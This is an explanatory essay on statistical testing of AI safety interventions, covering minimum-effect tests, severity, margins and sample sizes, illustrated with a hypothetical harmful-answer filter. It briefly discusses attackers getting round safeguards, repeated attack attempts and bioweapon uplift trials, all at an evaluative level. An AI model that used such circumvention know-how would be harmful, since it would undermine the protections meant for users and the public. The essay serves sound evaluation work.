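# Alternative Hypotheses and Smallest Effect Sizes in Evaluations of AI Safety Interventions

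## What a test against no difference shows

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, its training or the system around it that is meant to reduce harmful behaviour. Examples include a classifier that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers and extra training intended to make a model less deceptive. Evaluators test an intervention by comparing two conditions, or "arms". In a before-and-after comparison, they measure the old version of the system and later the new one. In a with-and-without comparison, they run one system over the same period with the intervention switched on and switched off. In both designs, each arm receives a set of prompts, a grader marks every answer as harmful or harmless, and the evaluators compare the rates of harmful answers in the two arms.

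The rates will usually differ a little even if the intervention does nothing, because each arm contains a limited number of prompts and a chatbot's answers vary between runs. Evaluators therefore apply a statistical test, usually a test against no difference, which can reject the hypothesis that the intervention has exactly zero effect. How useful that result is depends on the decision being made.

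### Five results from one filter

Suppose a company's chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of a certain kind of hostile prompt. The company is considering a filter that would cost money and slow the service, so it wants the filter only if the harmful-answer rate would fall by at least 3 percentage points, to 7% or lower. This 3-point reduction is the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would change the company's decision. The company chose this threshold before seeing any data.

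The effect size here is the cut in the harmful-answer rate, in percentage points. The null hypothesis is the statement that a test tries to reject, here "the cut is zero". The alternative hypothesis is the statement that a rejection supports, which is "the cut is not zero" unless somebody names a size. The p-value is the probability of data at least as far from the null as the observed data if the null is true. By convention, a result is "significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null is true, because the calculation assumes that it is. Alter and Counsell (2023) warn against this confusion in *Determining Negligible Associations in Regression*.

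Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated effect is real. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at the 5% level.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 prompts, and the model gives 100 harmful answers without the filter and 60 with it. The cut is 4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the cut would vary from one sample of prompts to another, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or 1.21 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the cut, from 1.6 to 6.4 points. For the p-value, Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, pointed out that testing a null of equal rates requires estimating a single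 rate from both samples together, here 8%. The standard error is again 1.21 points, so the cut is 3.3 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.001.

The same calculation gives the other rows below. It assumes a separate random draw of prompts for each arm.

| Result | Harmful answers without and with the filter | Prompts per arm | Cut in points (95% interval) | p-value | Is the cut at least 3 points? |
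|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 10% and 9.2% | 20,000 | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | 0.007 | No |
| (b) | 10% and 5% | 200 | 5 (−0.1 to 10.1) | 0.06 | Cannot tell |
| (c) | 10% and 4% | 2,000 | 6 (4.4 to 7.6) | below 0.001 | Yes |
| (d) | 10% and 9.8% | 2,000 | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.1) | 0.83 | No |
| (e) | 10% and 6% | 1,000 | 4 (1.6 to 6.4) | 0.001 | Cannot tell |

Results (a), (c) and (e) are significant and (b) and (d) are not, but the company needs to know whether the cut is at least 3 points. Only (c) justifies buying the filter, because its whole interval lies above 3 points. The intervals in (a) and (d) end at 1.4 and 2.1 points, so both results rule out a worthwhile cut, although (a) is clearly significant and (d) is far from significant. The intervals in (b) and (e) include 3 points, so the company does not yet know whether the filter is good enough. Someone who saw only the p-values would prefer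 the filter in (a), which removed 8% of the harmful answers, to the filter in (b), which may have removed half of them.

A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the sample. With 20,000 prompts per arm, any observed cut above about 0.6 points is significant, while with 200 per arm the cut has to exceed about 5 points. In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens gives an invented study of mood in which the same difference of 0.32 scale points has a p-value of 0.42 with 15 people per group and 0.003 with 200 per group. Lakens had set half a scale point as the smallest difference worth caring about, and the larger study's result is significant even though it rules out a difference of that size.

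### Where the practice comes from

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who did most to popularize significance tests, explained the idea in 1935 with a tea-tasting experiment. His colleague Muriel Bristol claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. As *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* recounts, Fisher proposed to reject the hypothesis that her choices were random, rather than to prove her claim. He called this the null hypothesis and wrote that it "is never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". A null of pure guessing suits this case well because any real ability to taste the difference would have been a surprise, and nobody needed to know how large it was.

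Fisher recommended 5% as the standard significance level in a 1925 book, whose tables listed only selected values. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, cites a letter in which Egon Pearson admitted that without those tables, the idea of controlling the first kind of error would not have come so readily to him and Jerzy Neyman.

Fisher left out the alternative. Neyman and Pearson considered an old puzzle about stars that lie close together in the sky. They argued that however improbable the grouping is under "chance", that alone is not evidence for any other particular cause. So instead of trying to decide whether a single hypothesis is true, they looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Such a rule has two error rates: how often it rejects a true hypothesis and how often it accepts a false one. The second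 cannot be calculated without a stated alternative. Neyman and Pearson compared balancing the two errors to a court's choice between convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, and left the balance to the investigator. Neyman (1957) later added that the importance of an error of the second kind depends on how false the null is. For the company, missing a filter that cuts harmful answers by 0.1 points does not matter, but missing one that cuts them by 6 points is a serious mistake.

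Fisher (1932), in *Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher*, recommended the paper to the Royal Society as a considerable advance, but he then spent decades opposing its central idea. One objection Lehmann collects is that nobody should believe a hypothesis merely because the facts at hand do not contradict it. Lehmann agrees but replies that power calculations are still useful. Another objection is that the frequency of the second kind of error is "incalculable" from the null alone, since it depends on how closely the rival hypothesis resembles the null. That is true, but it seems a better reason to state the rival than to ignore it. Fisher also held that an experienced researcher already knows which discrepancy is of interest. That may be so, but a reader of the evaluation knows it only if the researcher wrote it down. Lehmann concludes that the two approaches complement each other, and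 that a sound analysis reports the p-value and also considers power.

Stating an alternative solves only part of the problem. In Neyman and Pearson's example of two proportions, the hypothesis under test is still that the proportions are equal. The alternative helps to choose the test and the number of observations, but a significant result still rules out only a difference of zero. If the filter truly cut harmful answers by 1 percentage point, a test with 20,000 prompts per arm would come out significant about 93% of the time.

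In *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses*, Hodges and Lehmann (1954) distinguished statistical significance from what they called material significance, and modified the usual tests to reflect the difference. One of their tests replaces the null of no difference with the null that two means differ by no more than a stated amount. They proposed setting that amount at the smallest difference of practical interest. For the company, the corresponding null is "the cut is no more than 3 points". Of the five results, only (c) rejects this null.

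Six years later, the psychologist Jum Nunnally reached a similar conclusion in *The Place of Statistics in Psychology* (1960). He argued that the null of no difference is almost never true, so failing to reject it usually means that the sample was too small. He had once surveyed 700 people and found nearly all his correlations significant, including ones that made little sense, because at that sample size a correlation of 0.08 is enough for significance. He proposed instead a "fixed-increment" hypothesis, in which the experimenter states in advance how much of a difference is important. For example, if the regular way of teaching a course yields an average test score of 45, the experimenter might require a new method to yield at least 55.

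Nunnally himself doubted his proposal, however, because he thought very few experiments allow anyone to state the increment beforehand. He expected that a researcher who failed to show ten points would try nine, then eight. At that point the researcher is estimating the effect, and Nunnally preferred to do so openly, with confidence intervals. His doubt applies more to a science looking for general laws than to a company deciding whether to install a filter, because the company has to weigh the benefit against the cost eventually and can do so before the test as well as after. His preference for intervals is sound in both settings. In the table above, the intervals are enough to answer the company's question, and the p-values add little.

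### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if it were flawed. She calls this probability the severity of the test. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) trace the tradition of severe testing to Karl Popper, who valued honest attempts to prove a hypothesis wrong.

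Severity depends on the claim as well as the test and its result, so one result can support one claim well and another badly. After a rejection, *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* assesses a specific claim about how far the truth departs from the null. For the claim "the filter cuts harmful answers by more than 3 points", severity is the probability that the test would have shown a smaller cut than it did if the claim were just barely false, with true rates of 10% and 7%. This probability is above 0.999 for (c), 0.79 for (e), 0.76 for (b), and practically zero for (a).

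The last two figures are almost the same, so (b) and (e) give nearly equal evidence of an effect of at least 3 points, although (e) has a p-value of 0.001 and (b) is not significant. Both figures are too low to act on by the usual standards, since a filter with a true effect just under 3 points would do at least this well more than one time in five.

If the true cut were 3 points, a test like (d) would show a cut larger than 0.2 points more than 99.9% of the time. Result (d) is therefore strong evidence that the filter cuts less than 3 points, and a company that recorded it only as "not significant" would miss this.

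Mayo and Spanos (2006) call confusing statistical significance with substantive significance the "fallacy of rejection". In result (a), the fallacy would be to conclude from "the cut is not zero" that "the filter works" in the sense the company cares about. The test had almost no chance of showing that second claim to be false, because filters far too weak to be worth buying would also have passed.

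### What the plain test is good for

The test against no difference still has value. *There Is a Time and a Place for Significance Testing* (Mulaik, Raju and Harshman, 1997) defends it against critics who want to abandon it, arguing that a significance test provides prima facie evidence, which later evidence may overturn.

A test against no difference best supports a claim about direction. If a filter did nothing or made matters worse, a two-sided test at the 5% level would show a significant cut at most 2.5% of the time, so a significant cut is decent evidence that the filter lowers the harmful-answer rate. Result (a) passes this test with a severity of 0.997. Sometimes knowing the direction is enough. A researcher may want to know whether a new kind of training affects deception at all, or an operator may welcome any cut from a change that costs nothing and has no side effects. Nunnally's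 complaint that the null is never true also applies less to software than to people. A filter that never blocks anything has an effect of exactly zero, so it is useful to detect that a filter is doing something.

The plain test also needs no margin, which is a smallest effect of interest used as the boundary in a test. Margins can cause disputes. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe two trials of the anticoagulant ximelagatran. The trials aimed to show that its rate of strokes and related events was no more than 2 percentage points higher than that of warfarin, the standard drug. Both succeeded, but an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration judged the margin too generous and also worried about liver damage, and the agency refused approval. A null of zero avoids disputes over whether a margin is too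 generous. But the company that buys the filter because of result (a) has in effect accepted a margin close to zero without having to defend it.

The plain test also suits early exploratory work. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) describes how Fisher, in 1926, used the 5% level as a generous screen for agricultural innovations that might be useful. He regarded a fact as established only when a well-designed experiment rarely failed to reach that level. A team with forty candidate filters could screen them the same way and retest the survivors. It should expect about one filter to show a significant cut in harmful answers even if all forty are useless. The larger risk is that a small screen will miss useful filters. With 200 prompts per arm, a filter that truly cuts harmful answers from 10% to 7% has only about a 19% chance of a significant result, so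 the team would discard roughly four out of five filters that just meet the company's requirement.

### The claims it leaves unsupported

A significant result does not support the claim that the benefit is large enough, nor does it establish the observed figure. A press release based on (e) could report that the filter cuts harmful answers by 40%, even though the data are compatible with a reduction of about 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points from a rate of 10%.

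A lack of significance, however high the p-value, does not support the claim that the intervention has no effect or one too small to matter. Result (d) rules out a worthwhile cut because its interval ends below 3 points. The same rates from 500 prompts per arm would give a higher p-value, 0.92 instead of 0.83, but an interval from −3.5 to 3.9 points, so a worthwhile cut would still be possible.

Treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect is most tempting when the evaluator hopes to find none, as with side effects. Many interventions make a model refuse harmless requests more often, and "no significant increase in refusals" sounds reassuring. Alter and Counsell point out that this reasoning is perverse because, when an effect is tiny but not exactly zero, the evaluator is most likely to call it negligible with a small sample and least likely with a large one. An evaluator who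 wanted to report no side effects would therefore have a reason to test as little as possible.

The same mistake occurs in comparisons between interventions. If one filter produces a statistically significant reduction and another does not, this does not show that the first is better. To establish that, evaluators need to compare the two filters directly and report an interval for the difference between them.

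## Stating the claim and the smallest effect that matters

Someone who says a safety intervention "worked" may be making any of four claims. Each has its own null hypothesis, which the evaluator must reject before making the claim. In the last column, the 3-point margin is the one the company chose for its filter. The figures for refusals and the ceiling are only examples.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject | Test | Null for the company's filter |
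|---|---|---|---|
| Harm fell | Harm did not fall | Test against no difference, with a check of direction | The cut is zero or negative |
| Harm fell by enough | The cut is no larger than the margin | Minimum-effect test | The cut is 3 points or less |
| Side effects are acceptable | The side effect is at least as large as its margin | Non-inferiority test | Wrong refusals rose by 0.5 points or more |
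| Remaining harm is below a ceiling | The remaining rate is at or above the ceiling | One-sided test of a single rate | With the filter, 5% or more of answers are harmful |

The first claim needs no margin, but somebody has to choose one for each of the other three. In the last two rows, the null hypothesis is that the filter causes too many wrong refusals or that too much harm remains. A test with little data will usually fail to reject these nulls, so it no longer provides reassurance by default.

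A large enough reduction in the harmful-answer rate does not guarantee a low enough remaining rate, though the two are easily confused. A filter that lowers a model's rate from 40% to 20% far exceeds a 3-point margin but leaves the rate well above a 5% ceiling. A model whose rate falls from 4% to 2% is under the ceiling, but it was already under it without the filter. A ceiling claim describes the finished system, so testing it requires data from only one arm and does not show what the intervention contributed.

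"It worked" usually combines several of these claims, and then each one must pass its test. In result (c), the filter cut harmful answers from 10% to 4% with 2,000 prompts per arm, which passes three of the four tests. The remaining rate is at most 4.7% at the one-sided 5% level, which is under the example ceiling. But nobody counted wrong refusals, so the company cannot yet say the filter worked if "worked" includes not annoying customers.

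Joint claims do not need a correction for multiple testing. If "it worked" is false, at least one of its parts is false, and the test of that part will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time, so all the tests will pass together at most 5% of the time. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* applies the same argument to the equivalence test, in which two one-sided tests must both succeed. Requiring every test to pass does reduce power. If three independent tests each have a 90% chance of passing when their claims are true, all three pass only 73% of the time, and each would need a power of about 93% for all three to pass 80% of the time. An evaluator who will announce success if any one of several measures improves does need a correction, because each added measure is another chance of a false success.

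### The baseline

The size of an effect depends on what the evaluator compares the intervention with. Suppose a model without safeguards gives harmful answers to 40% of hostile prompts, training it to refuse lowers this to 10%, and adding a filter lowers it to 7%. The filter reduces harmful answers by 3 percentage points, while all the safeguards together reduce them by 33. A company deciding whether to buy the filter needs the 3-point figure. A developer could quote the 33-point figure in an announcement about the filter without stating anything false.

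*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results for a model both with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards approximate what an attacker could do after getting round them by clever prompting, further training or stealing the model. The results with safeguards show how well they hold against the attacks the testers tried, but other attacks may succeed.

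Both results matter because the same result for one version can call for different decisions depending on the other. If the protected model refuses dangerous requests and the bare model has no dangerous capabilities, the developer can probably release the model, even as a download. If the protected model refuses but the bare model is dangerous, releasing it through a controlled interface may be safe, but offering it for download is not. If the protected model complies with dangerous requests but the bare model is too weak to help anyone, release may still be acceptable, although the same safeguards would fail on a more capable successor. If the protected model complies and the bare model is dangerous, the developer needs stronger safeguards before any release.

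Bowen and colleagues surveyed practice up to early 2025 and found that developers seldom reported results for both the protected and unprotected versions of a model. OpenAI did so for o1. Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. Outside evaluators mostly tested protected models, possibly because they had no access to unprotected ones.

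The bare model must also have no safeguards left. Meta published cybersecurity tests of models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests. Such a baseline understates both the danger of the model and the effect of the safeguards. Some developers train a model for usefulness and refusal together, so they have to build a version without safeguards for the test. That version may differ from the original in more than its safeguards, in which case the comparison measures the combined effect of all the differences.

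Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can also use what people can do without the AI system as a baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people who have the model and ordinary tools, such as a search engine, with people who have only the ordinary tools. It also recommends testing the model alone, to see whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its output. Without the group that has only ordinary tools, an evaluator cannot tell dangerous help from information that anyone could have looked up.

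### Units and requests

If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of hostile prompts, a cut of 3 percentage points is also a 30% reduction. At a starting rate of 1%, a 30% reduction is 0.3 points, and a 3-point reduction is impossible. A decision about one deployment calls for an absolute margin, because harm and cost both depend on the number of answers. A relative margin is easier to apply across models, but only if the filter catches roughly the same share of harmful answers in each, which somebody has to check.

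Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. Because the ratio has no units, evaluators can compare tasks that they score differently. However, a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5, although the second means that far more additional people can do the task. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues propose to treat as a warning sign in itself. An evaluator who uses a ratio should report the two rates as well.

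The population of requests matters as much as the unit. A filter may cut harmful answers by 3 points on published attack prompts but by much less on attacks that people invent after the filter is in place. An average can also hide a failure on the most dangerous requests, such as questions about biological weapons, if these make up a small part of the set. Evaluators should therefore state which requests the margin applies to, and a separate margin for the most dangerous category is often worthwhile.

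It should also state what counts as one trial. Suppose an attacker can try 20 times and each attempt succeeds independently. At a success rate of 10% per attempt, the attacker gets at least one harmful answer 88% of the time, and at 7% this falls to 77%. With 100 attempts, the attacker almost always succeeds at either rate, so the 3-point cut that the company wants would hardly hinder someone that persistent. It would still reduce the harm from people who ask only once.

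### Margins derived from consequences

The best way to justify a margin is with a risk model, which estimates the harm that attempts at misuse would cause. Suppose an operator expects 2,000 serious attempts a year to obtain one kind of dangerous help, and each harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an incident. If the operator will accept at most a 1% chance of an incident per year, it can allow 100 harmful answers a year, or 5% of attempts. If the model currently gives harmful answers to 10% of attempts, the smallest reduction that matters is 5 percentage points.

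Such a model shows the reasons for the margin, and a critic can dispute each input separately. But the inputs may be very uncertain. If the true number of attempts could be ten times higher or lower, the acceptable rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Even so, the operator can see from the calculation that counting attempts would be more useful than refining the test.

Weighing costs against benefits requires less knowledge of the world, because we only need to find how large an effect would justify the intervention's cost. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of a programme to prevent eye irritation that costs $20 per person per year. If people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of irritation, the programme has to prevent at least half a day per person per year.

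The same method works for a filter whose main drawback is wrong refusals. Suppose it wrongly refuses an extra 0.2% of all requests, and the operator judges one harmful answer to be 50 times as bad as one wrong refusal. In a million requests, the filter causes 2,000 wrong refusals, which are as bad as 40 harmful answers. It must therefore prevent harmful answers on at least 40 requests in a million, or 0.004%. If 0.1% of requests are harm-seeking, that is 1,000 in a million, so the filter must reduce the share of them that succeed by at least 4 percentage points.

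In general, the break-even cut is r / (L × q), where r is the share of all requests the filter wrongly refuses, L is the number of wrong refusals that are as bad as one harmful answer, and q is the share of all requests that are harmful. The values below give this cut in percentage points when r is 0.2%.

| One harmful answer is as bad as | 1% of traffic seeks harm | 0.1% seeks harm | 0.01% seeks harm |
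|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong refusals | 2 | 20 | impossible |
| 50 wrong refusals | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| 200 wrong refusals | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 wrong refusals | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |

If harm-seeking requests succeed 10% of the time without the filter, no filter can cut the rate by more than 10 points. Where the entry is 20 or 40, a filter with this many wrong refusals is then not worth having, however well it works. Where the entry is 10, the filter must stop every harm-seeking request that would otherwise succeed. The margin depends as much on the amount of hostile traffic, which the operator can measure, as on the moral judgment.

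The formula also works backwards, from a margin to the ratio it implies. With 0.1% hostile traffic and no other drawbacks, a company that insists on a 3-point margin for this filter is treating one harmful answer as about 67 times as bad as a wrong refusal. People who cannot name a ratio may find it easier to say whether a given ratio sounds right. Using one ratio for all harmful answers is a simplification, since a recipe for a nerve agent is far worse than an insult. An operator concerned about both should do a separate calculation for each.

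Separate margins can also lead a company to reject a filter that passes the break-even test. Suppose a filter raises the rate of wrong refusals by 0.25 percentage points and cuts the rate of harmful answers to hostile requests by 6 points. At a ratio of 50, it breaks even with a cut of 5 points, so it is worth having, but a company with a fixed limit of 0.2 points on extra refusals would reject it. A company willing to trade one against the other can instead subtract the weighted refusals from the harm prevented and test whether the result is above zero. Separate margins make more sense when a side effect is unacceptable beyond some point, whatever the benefit.

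For side effects that people can feel, an evaluator can also ask people whether they notice a change. Researchers measure something twice, ask each person whether it has changed, and take the average change among those who answer "a little". *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* reports an average change of 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale among people who said their mood had changed a little. An operator could use a similar method to find the smallest rise in refusals that its customers notice. The method is less suitable for misuse because the victims are not among those surveyed.

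### Margins from safety frameworks

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the protections each one calls for. A threshold in such a framework is useful as a margin because the developer wrote it before the test and stated what happens when it is reached.

The clearest attempt to measure a model against such a threshold concerns biological weapons. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document describing the model's tests) includes a "bioweapons acquisition uplift trial". According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.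 The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it examined.

Small groups leave an uplift ratio very uncertain. Suppose ten people without the model score 25 out of 100 on average, ten people with it score 60, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. The ratio is 2.4, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 4.1. This result would rule out a fivefold uplift but not a threefold one. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as their example of the smallest effect of safety concern and advise planning for 95% power to detect it, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also advise running an equivalence test before calling a non-significant uplift safe. A developer who adopts the fivefold threshold still has to justify it, since doing so means treating a fourfold uplift as tolerable.

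A developer also has to decide what to do when the result is unclear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Anthropic had not shown that the model was over the threshold. In the terms used here, the null hypothesis was "the model is dangerous", and Anthropic acted as if it were true because it could not reject it. This rule is sensible when treating a dangerous model as safe could be catastrophic.

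Anthropic's 2026 documents rely more on overall judgment. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the version of Anthropic's framework adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds. The framework now separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2. Anthropic says the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, though it is uncertain about this.

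The wording of these thresholds can change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the CB-2 threshold once concerned help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. It now concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Whether or not that is fair, an evaluator who had built a test around the old wording would have to check that it still fits the new one.

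A framework threshold also describes how dangerous a system is, so it usually sets a maximum level of danger rather than a minimum reduction. To set a margin for a particular safeguard, the developer has to calculate how much the safeguard must reduce the danger to keep the system below the threshold, which requires numbers that the threshold's wording doesn't include.

### Keeping a share of an older safeguard's effect

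A company that wants to replace a safeguard that already works can borrow a method from drug trials. Researchers comparing a new drug with an established one often require the new drug to keep a set share of the older drug's benefit, such as half. They may accept a somewhat less effective drug if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

Suppose the filter in result (c) is now the established safeguard. It cut harmful answers by 6 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 7.6. A cautious company takes the lower end, 4.4 points, as the filter's effect and requires any replacement to keep at least half of it. A cheaper filter then passes if the data rule out a harmful-answer rate 2.2 points or more above the old filter's.

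This method needs no estimate of damage, and it ties the margin to a measured benefit. But it works only if the old filter is still as effective as it was when tested. If attackers have since learned to get round it and its true effect has fallen to 2 points, a replacement that is 2.2 points worse provides no benefit. Also, if each new filter only has to keep half of its predecessor's effect, the third replacement may retain only an eighth of the original benefit. The company can prevent this by always measuring against the original effect.

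### Two weak grounds

Many researchers take their margin from a convention. Jacob Cohen proposed standard values for small, medium and large effects, and software for planning studies often asks for one of them. For two proportions, the measure is Cohen's h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, and a value of 0.20 counts as small.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, used this value in a study of a safety layer for chatbots that talk to people in distress. A small classifier reads each message together with the conversation so far and flags signs that the user may harm themselves or others. A second model checks the flagged messages, and if it confirms the risk, the layer gives the chatbot instructions for responding to a crisis. The researchers created conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, with the layer on and off.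 Five licensed psychologists judged whether each response to a risk was clear and proportionate, without knowing whether the layer was on.

Areias and colleagues set h = 0.20 as the "minimum clinically meaningful effect" and calculated that they needed at least 197 conversations containing risk for each chatbot to reach 80% power. They had no earlier data to base this value on and gave no clinical reason for it. The sample size matches ((1.960 + 0.842) / 0.20)², which is slightly more than 196 and rounds up to 197.

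With the layer on, the estimated share of proper responses rose 59.2 points for the open model Qwen3.5-27B, from 28.3% to 87.5%, and 25.6 points for GPT-5-chat, from 62.9% to 88.5%. The stated minimum, an h of 0.20, corresponds to a gain of about 9 points from either starting rate. For Qwen, the 95% intervals with and without the layer are 21 points apart, which is convincing evidence that the benefit exceeds the minimum. The evidence for GPT-5-chat falls just short, because the interval for its gain runs from 7.2 to 50.0 points. Areias and colleagues compared both results with zero but not with their smallest effect.

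The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on the population. The researchers drew equal numbers of safe, self-harm and harm-to-others stories, and the layer flagged about 15% of the safe conversations and missed about 8% of the risky ones. If only 5% of real conversations contained risk, about three-quarters of the layer's flags would be false alarms. The researchers' plan set a smallest effect for the benefit but didn't specify how many false alarms would be acceptable.

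Cohen's h caused few problems in this study because the starting rates were moderate and the effects were large, but it can give absurd results for rare harms. The table shows the fall in the rate that corresponds to a "small" effect of 0.20.

| Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.1% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 91% |
| 1% | practically 0% | practically 100% |

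If fewer than about 1% of answers are harmful to begin with, even a filter that removes all of them has less than a "small" effect by this standard. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, object that such benchmarks ignore the methods, the people affected, and the costs and benefits. They object to margins copied from effects in earlier studies for the same reason. Earlier results help predict how large an effect will be, but they give no reason to think that an effect of that size matters.

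The budget is also a weak basis for choosing the margin. Every design has a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that it would detect with a stated power. With 200 prompts per arm and a starting rate of 10%, a test against no difference has 80% power to detect a cut of about 7 points. With 20,000 per arm, the figure is about 0.8 points. A company that used these figures as its margin would require a 7-point cut in the first case and accept a 0.8-point cut in the second, even though the filter, its price and the harm are the same in both. The company should choose the margin on other grounds, then compare the minimum detectable effect with it. If the minimum detectable effect is larger than the margin, the company needs more data or should admit that the test will probably be inconclusive.

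Margins based on detectability have one legitimate use, which is checking somebody else's claim. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn suggested asking whether a repeat study can rule out any effect that the original study had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting. For a vendor that tested its filter with 200 prompts per arm, that effect is a cut of about 4 points. A larger study that rules out a 4-point cut undermines the vendor's evidence, because the vendor's test had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting anything smaller. As *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out, the filter might still have a smaller effect that somebody cares about.

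### The objection that margins are arbitrary

Skeptics may object that all these methods rest on judgment, so an evaluator can choose whatever margin gives the desired answer. Evidence from psychology partly supports this suspicion. Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed 42 articles that used minimum-effect tests and found 60 smallest effects of interest. Researchers gave no justification for 17 of them (29%). They based another quarter on effects from earlier research and 10% on benchmarks such as Cohen's. They based none on a cost-benefit analysis alone. They set six of the 60 after the study, and the timing of ten more was unclear. Justifications were less common for equivalence tests. An earlier review that Riesthuis and Cribbie cite found one in only 23 of 122 studies.

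Psychologists often test theories without a particular decision to make, so they have fewer natural ways to choose a margin than a company deciding whether to buy a filter. The figures show how often people skip the reasoning when nobody demands it, which doesn't mean the reasoning is impossible.

One answer to the objection is to publish the calculation along with the margin, so that other people can improve the reasoning. A reader who thinks a harmful answer is 200 times as bad as a wrong refusal, rather than 50 times, can change the number and see that the required cut falls from 4 points to 1. Riesthuis and Cribbie similarly say that the smallest effect does not have to be perfect.

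Evaluators can also report the outcome for several margins. In result (e), the filter cut harmful answers by 4 points with a standard error of 1.21. The claim is one-sided, so the evaluator subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the 4 points, which leaves 2.0. The result passes a minimum-effect test with a margin of 1 point, barely passes at 2 and fails at 3. Readers don't need to agree on a margin if theirs are all below 2 points or all above it, because they will reach the same conclusion.

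A study can also report the tightest margin that its data support, without choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) did this when testing whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. Ferrara altered the computation in some runs but not others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The measure was the probability that a model's answer would rank an altered run above an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 11,216 paired trials, the result was about 0.5007.

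Ferrara then applied an equivalence test. Such a test normally starts from a fixed margin, but Ferrara solved for the smallest margin at which it would still succeed. That margin, the observed distance from 0.5 plus a multiple of the standard error, was 0.15 percentage points. Someone who considers an advantage of 1 point, or even 0.2 points, too small for any practical use can therefore conclude that the ability is negligible.

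For the company's filter, the corresponding figures are cuts of more than 4.7 points in result (c), 2.0 in (e) and 0.3 in (a). For (d), where the filter seemed to do almost nothing, the data support the claim that the cut is smaller than 1.8 points. These numbers are one-sided confidence limits, and readers can compare them with their own margins.

This method leaves the decision to the reader, which suits a published study better than a company deciding whether to install something. A company that sees the supported margin before deciding what would have been enough loses the protection of choosing in advance. The bound also applies only to the outcome tested, which in Ferrara's case was the models' direct answers. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer ranked altered and unaltered runs correctly 64.7% of the time.

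## How many trials the evaluation needs

Once the company has chosen its 3-point margin, it has to decide how many prompts to put in each arm. With too few prompts, the test will probably fail to show that even an excellent filter is good enough, while too many waste money on grading. One formula gives both the number of prompts needed and what a test of a fixed size can detect.

### The sample-size formula

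Let p₁ be the true harmful-answer rate without the filter and p₂ the true rate with it, so the true cut is D = p₁ − p₂. Let M be the margin and n the number of prompts per arm. The observed cut has a standard error of √(V / n), where V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

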